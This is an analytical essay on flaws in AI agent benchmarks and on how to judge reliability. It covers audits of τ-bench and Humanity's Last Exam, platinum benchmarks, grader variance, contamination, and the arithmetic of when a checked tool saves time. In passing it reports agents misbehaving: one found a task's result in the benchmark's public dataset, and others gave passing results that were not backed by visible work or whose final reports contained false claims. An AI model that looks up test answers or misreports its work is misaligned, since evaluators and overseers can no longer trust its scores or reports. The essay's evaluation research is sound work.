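An audit by Amazon researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton study left those out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did a separate audit before they knew of Amazon's and reported 25 faulty tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. In nine, the expected actions violated the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the agent was not allowed to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

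Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents consistently passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, so much of their apparent unreliability on the full test came from faults in the test.

The two audits agreed on only 20 faulty tasks, so five of the 26 that the Princeton study kept may also be faulty. This weakens its airline results somewhat. It probably matters less for consistency than for accuracy, because an agent that fails an impossible task every time still counts as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability scores improved the most when they moved from the full set to the 26 tasks. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

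Grading errors can also raise a model's score. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 24 airline tasks should end with no change to the database. *Veritas* (2026) found that the grader can't distinguish a correct run on those tasks from one in which the agent did nothing.

Harder tests are harder to mark correctly because fewer people can check the answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A physicist who answered every question correctly would therefore score about 84% on them. That is hard to reconcile with the score of about 90% that Live Science reported for specialists in their own fields, though the physics sample is small.

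Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 of the exam's questions in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The 73% that they did not accept unchanged includes doubtful questions as well as wrong ones, so it is not an error rate. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. The best score reported by February 2026 was about 10 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, so correcting the exam changed scores about as much as that progress did.

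Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes language models, and they used models' answers to help decide which questions were faulty. Experts made the final decisions, but some of the gain could come from revisions that moved the answer key towards the answers models tend to give. An audit by people who had not seen any model's answers would show whether this happened.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up easy tests. They gave samples from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed badly written questions, such as one that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. They call the results "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

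On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, the average model's error rate fell from about 6% on the original test to 1.6% on the revised one. Most of the original errors were therefore due to flaws in the test, but some were real mistakes by the models. Several leading models of January 2025 were told that someone had stirred coffee with a pen and that "it got full of ink", and they answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

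Developers usually stop using a test once models score 90% to 95%, and blame the remaining errors on the questions. Vendrow and colleagues object that a test of reliability should begin at that point. Their method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. The cleaned SVAMP sample also has only 273 questions, so a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 1%, which is far from enough to establish 99.9% reliability.

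### Leaked answers, changing tests and unreliable graders

A correct answer is poor evidence of ability if the model could look it up. Contamination usually means that test questions were in a model's training data, but an agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a task's result in the benchmark's public dataset and noted that the dataset was for testing AI agents. Researchers could see this in the log of the agent's actions but not in the final score.

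New questions reduce contamination but make it harder to compare scores over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' time horizons on the old and new versions of METR's test. If one model had twice the horizon of another on the old version, it tended to have about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one. A trend line that joined old scores to new ones would therefore mix progress with a change of scale. Seven models are too few to measure this distortion well, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

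Costa also found that 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit came from METR. Any mistake in METR's tasks or scoring would affect all 52, so they do not independently confirm a trend. METR's large share partly reflects Costa's choices, since the audit began as an attempt to relate METR's horizons to training compute. Even so, forecasters would have much better evidence if another organisation measured time horizons with its own tasks.

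Graders introduce errors of their own. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when a different language model judged them. If a company changes both its model and its judge between releases, a better score may not mean better answers. Testers can check for this by having the new judge regrade the old model's answers.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested whether recorded successes deserved to count. They took 84 passes by five agent configurations on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and required four things of each:

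- The test's own grader gives the same result when someone runs it again.
- The answer comes from work visible in the log.
- The agent's final report contains no serious false claim.
- The result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

Only 19 of the 84 passes met all four conditions. Some scored zero when the researchers reran the grader on the saved work. The count of 19 probably understates the real successes, because a pass also failed the check if the researchers could not rerun its grader. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of all tasks changed band over the five runs. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 42% of 180 passes met all four conditions.

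*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks, concluded that very few rigorously test the abilities they are supposed to measure.

### When does a 95% accurate tool save time?

Suppose a person takes w minutes to do a task by hand. A tool does it with accuracy a, the person spends c minutes checking the result, and if it is wrong the person does the task from scratch. If the checking catches every mistake, the average time is

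c + (1 − a) × w

This is less than w only if c is less than a × w. For a one-hour task and a 95% accurate tool, checking must take less than 57 minutes. The checking times below are invented.

| One-hour task | Time to check | Average time, 95% accurate tool | Average time, 99% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet whose totals are known | 5 min | 8 min | 5.6 min |
| Summary of a long contract | 30 min | 33 min | 30.6 min |
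| Legal memo whose every source needs rereading | 58 min | 61 min | 58.6 min |

The same tool saves 52 minutes on the spreadsheet but adds a minute to the memo. Raising its accuracy from 95% to 99% saves only 2.4 minutes on either task. A developer could save far more time on the memo by linking each claim to the exact passage that supports it, cutting the checking time from 58 minutes to 20.

Identifying the doubtful results can also save time. Suppose the tool marks 20% of its memos as uncertain and these include four-fifths of the wrong ones. If the lawyer checks only those, the average time falls from 61 minutes to 14 (0.2 × 58 for checking plus 0.04 × 60 for redoing). But 1% of the memos will then go out with an undetected mistake, so this makes sense only if such mistakes do little harm.

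If nobody checks the tool's output, whether it saves time depends on how long its mistakes take to fix, as with the invoices earlier. If each mistake takes 40 hours to fix, a 95% accurate tool creates an average of two hours of repairs for every task that would take one hour by hand. People make mistakes too, so a full comparison would subtract the time needed to fix theirs.

### Which measure suits which decision?

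For a drafting aid that a person checks, the best test is to give people real work with and without the tool and measure the total time, including corrections, and the remaining mistakes. Success on every attempt matters less here. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability.

**An agent that works unattended.** Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when working unattended. Before relying on an agent, a company needs an upper limit on its failure rate for the company's own tasks, including rare and awkward ones. The company could get this limit by having the agent propose actions while staff continue to do the work. At 300 varied cases a day, collecting 3,000 would take ten working days.

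The company should count severe failures separately. If none occurs in 3,000 cases, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but an agent that handles 100,000 cases a year could still cause up to 100 severe failures in that time. For actions such as deleting a database, requiring human approval gives better protection than any test a company could afford. The company should also measure how often the agent reports its own failures, because people can't correct failures they don't know about.

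Someone forecasting AGI learns little from whether an agent is 99.9% or 99.99% reliable at processing invoices. It would be more useful to test old and new models on many kinds of unfamiliar task, using the same version of each test under the same conditions. The results would include success rates on repeated attempts and the performance of people given the same tools and time. If the forecaster defines AGI as the ability to do most jobs, records of finished work, such as those OpenAI keeps on its own research, are more direct evidence than any exam.

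### A profile or a single number?

Costa and the Princeton researchers favour a profile, which reports several measures side by side, because agents that behave differently can have the same headline score. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed about the same share of airline tasks five times out of five. But GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when customers pressed for exceptions to the rules, a costly difference that an airline would miss if it compared only the headline scores.

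Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a single accuracy score is simple to calculate, makes systems easy to compare and gives developers a clear target. A profile of several measures also gives companies more results to choose from when they advertise. If a new model is no better than the old one on any of 12 independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

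The two approaches are easier to reconcile for a particular use than for models in general. A law firm knows roughly what an hour of checking costs and how much harm a false citation does, so it can combine accuracy, checking time and undetected mistakes into an average cost per memo. Another firm with different costs could use the same profile and rightly choose a different model. Because an average could hide severe failures, each firm should also set a limit on them and reject any model that exceeds it.

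No single weighting of the measures suits every user, so testers making public comparisons could publish the full profile of scores. They could also name the headline measure before they see the results, which would stop companies from choosing the most flattering one afterwards. For agents meant to work alone, success on every attempt would be a better headline measure than average accuracy. A score that deducts points for wrong answers would be better for factual questions than one that rewards guessing.
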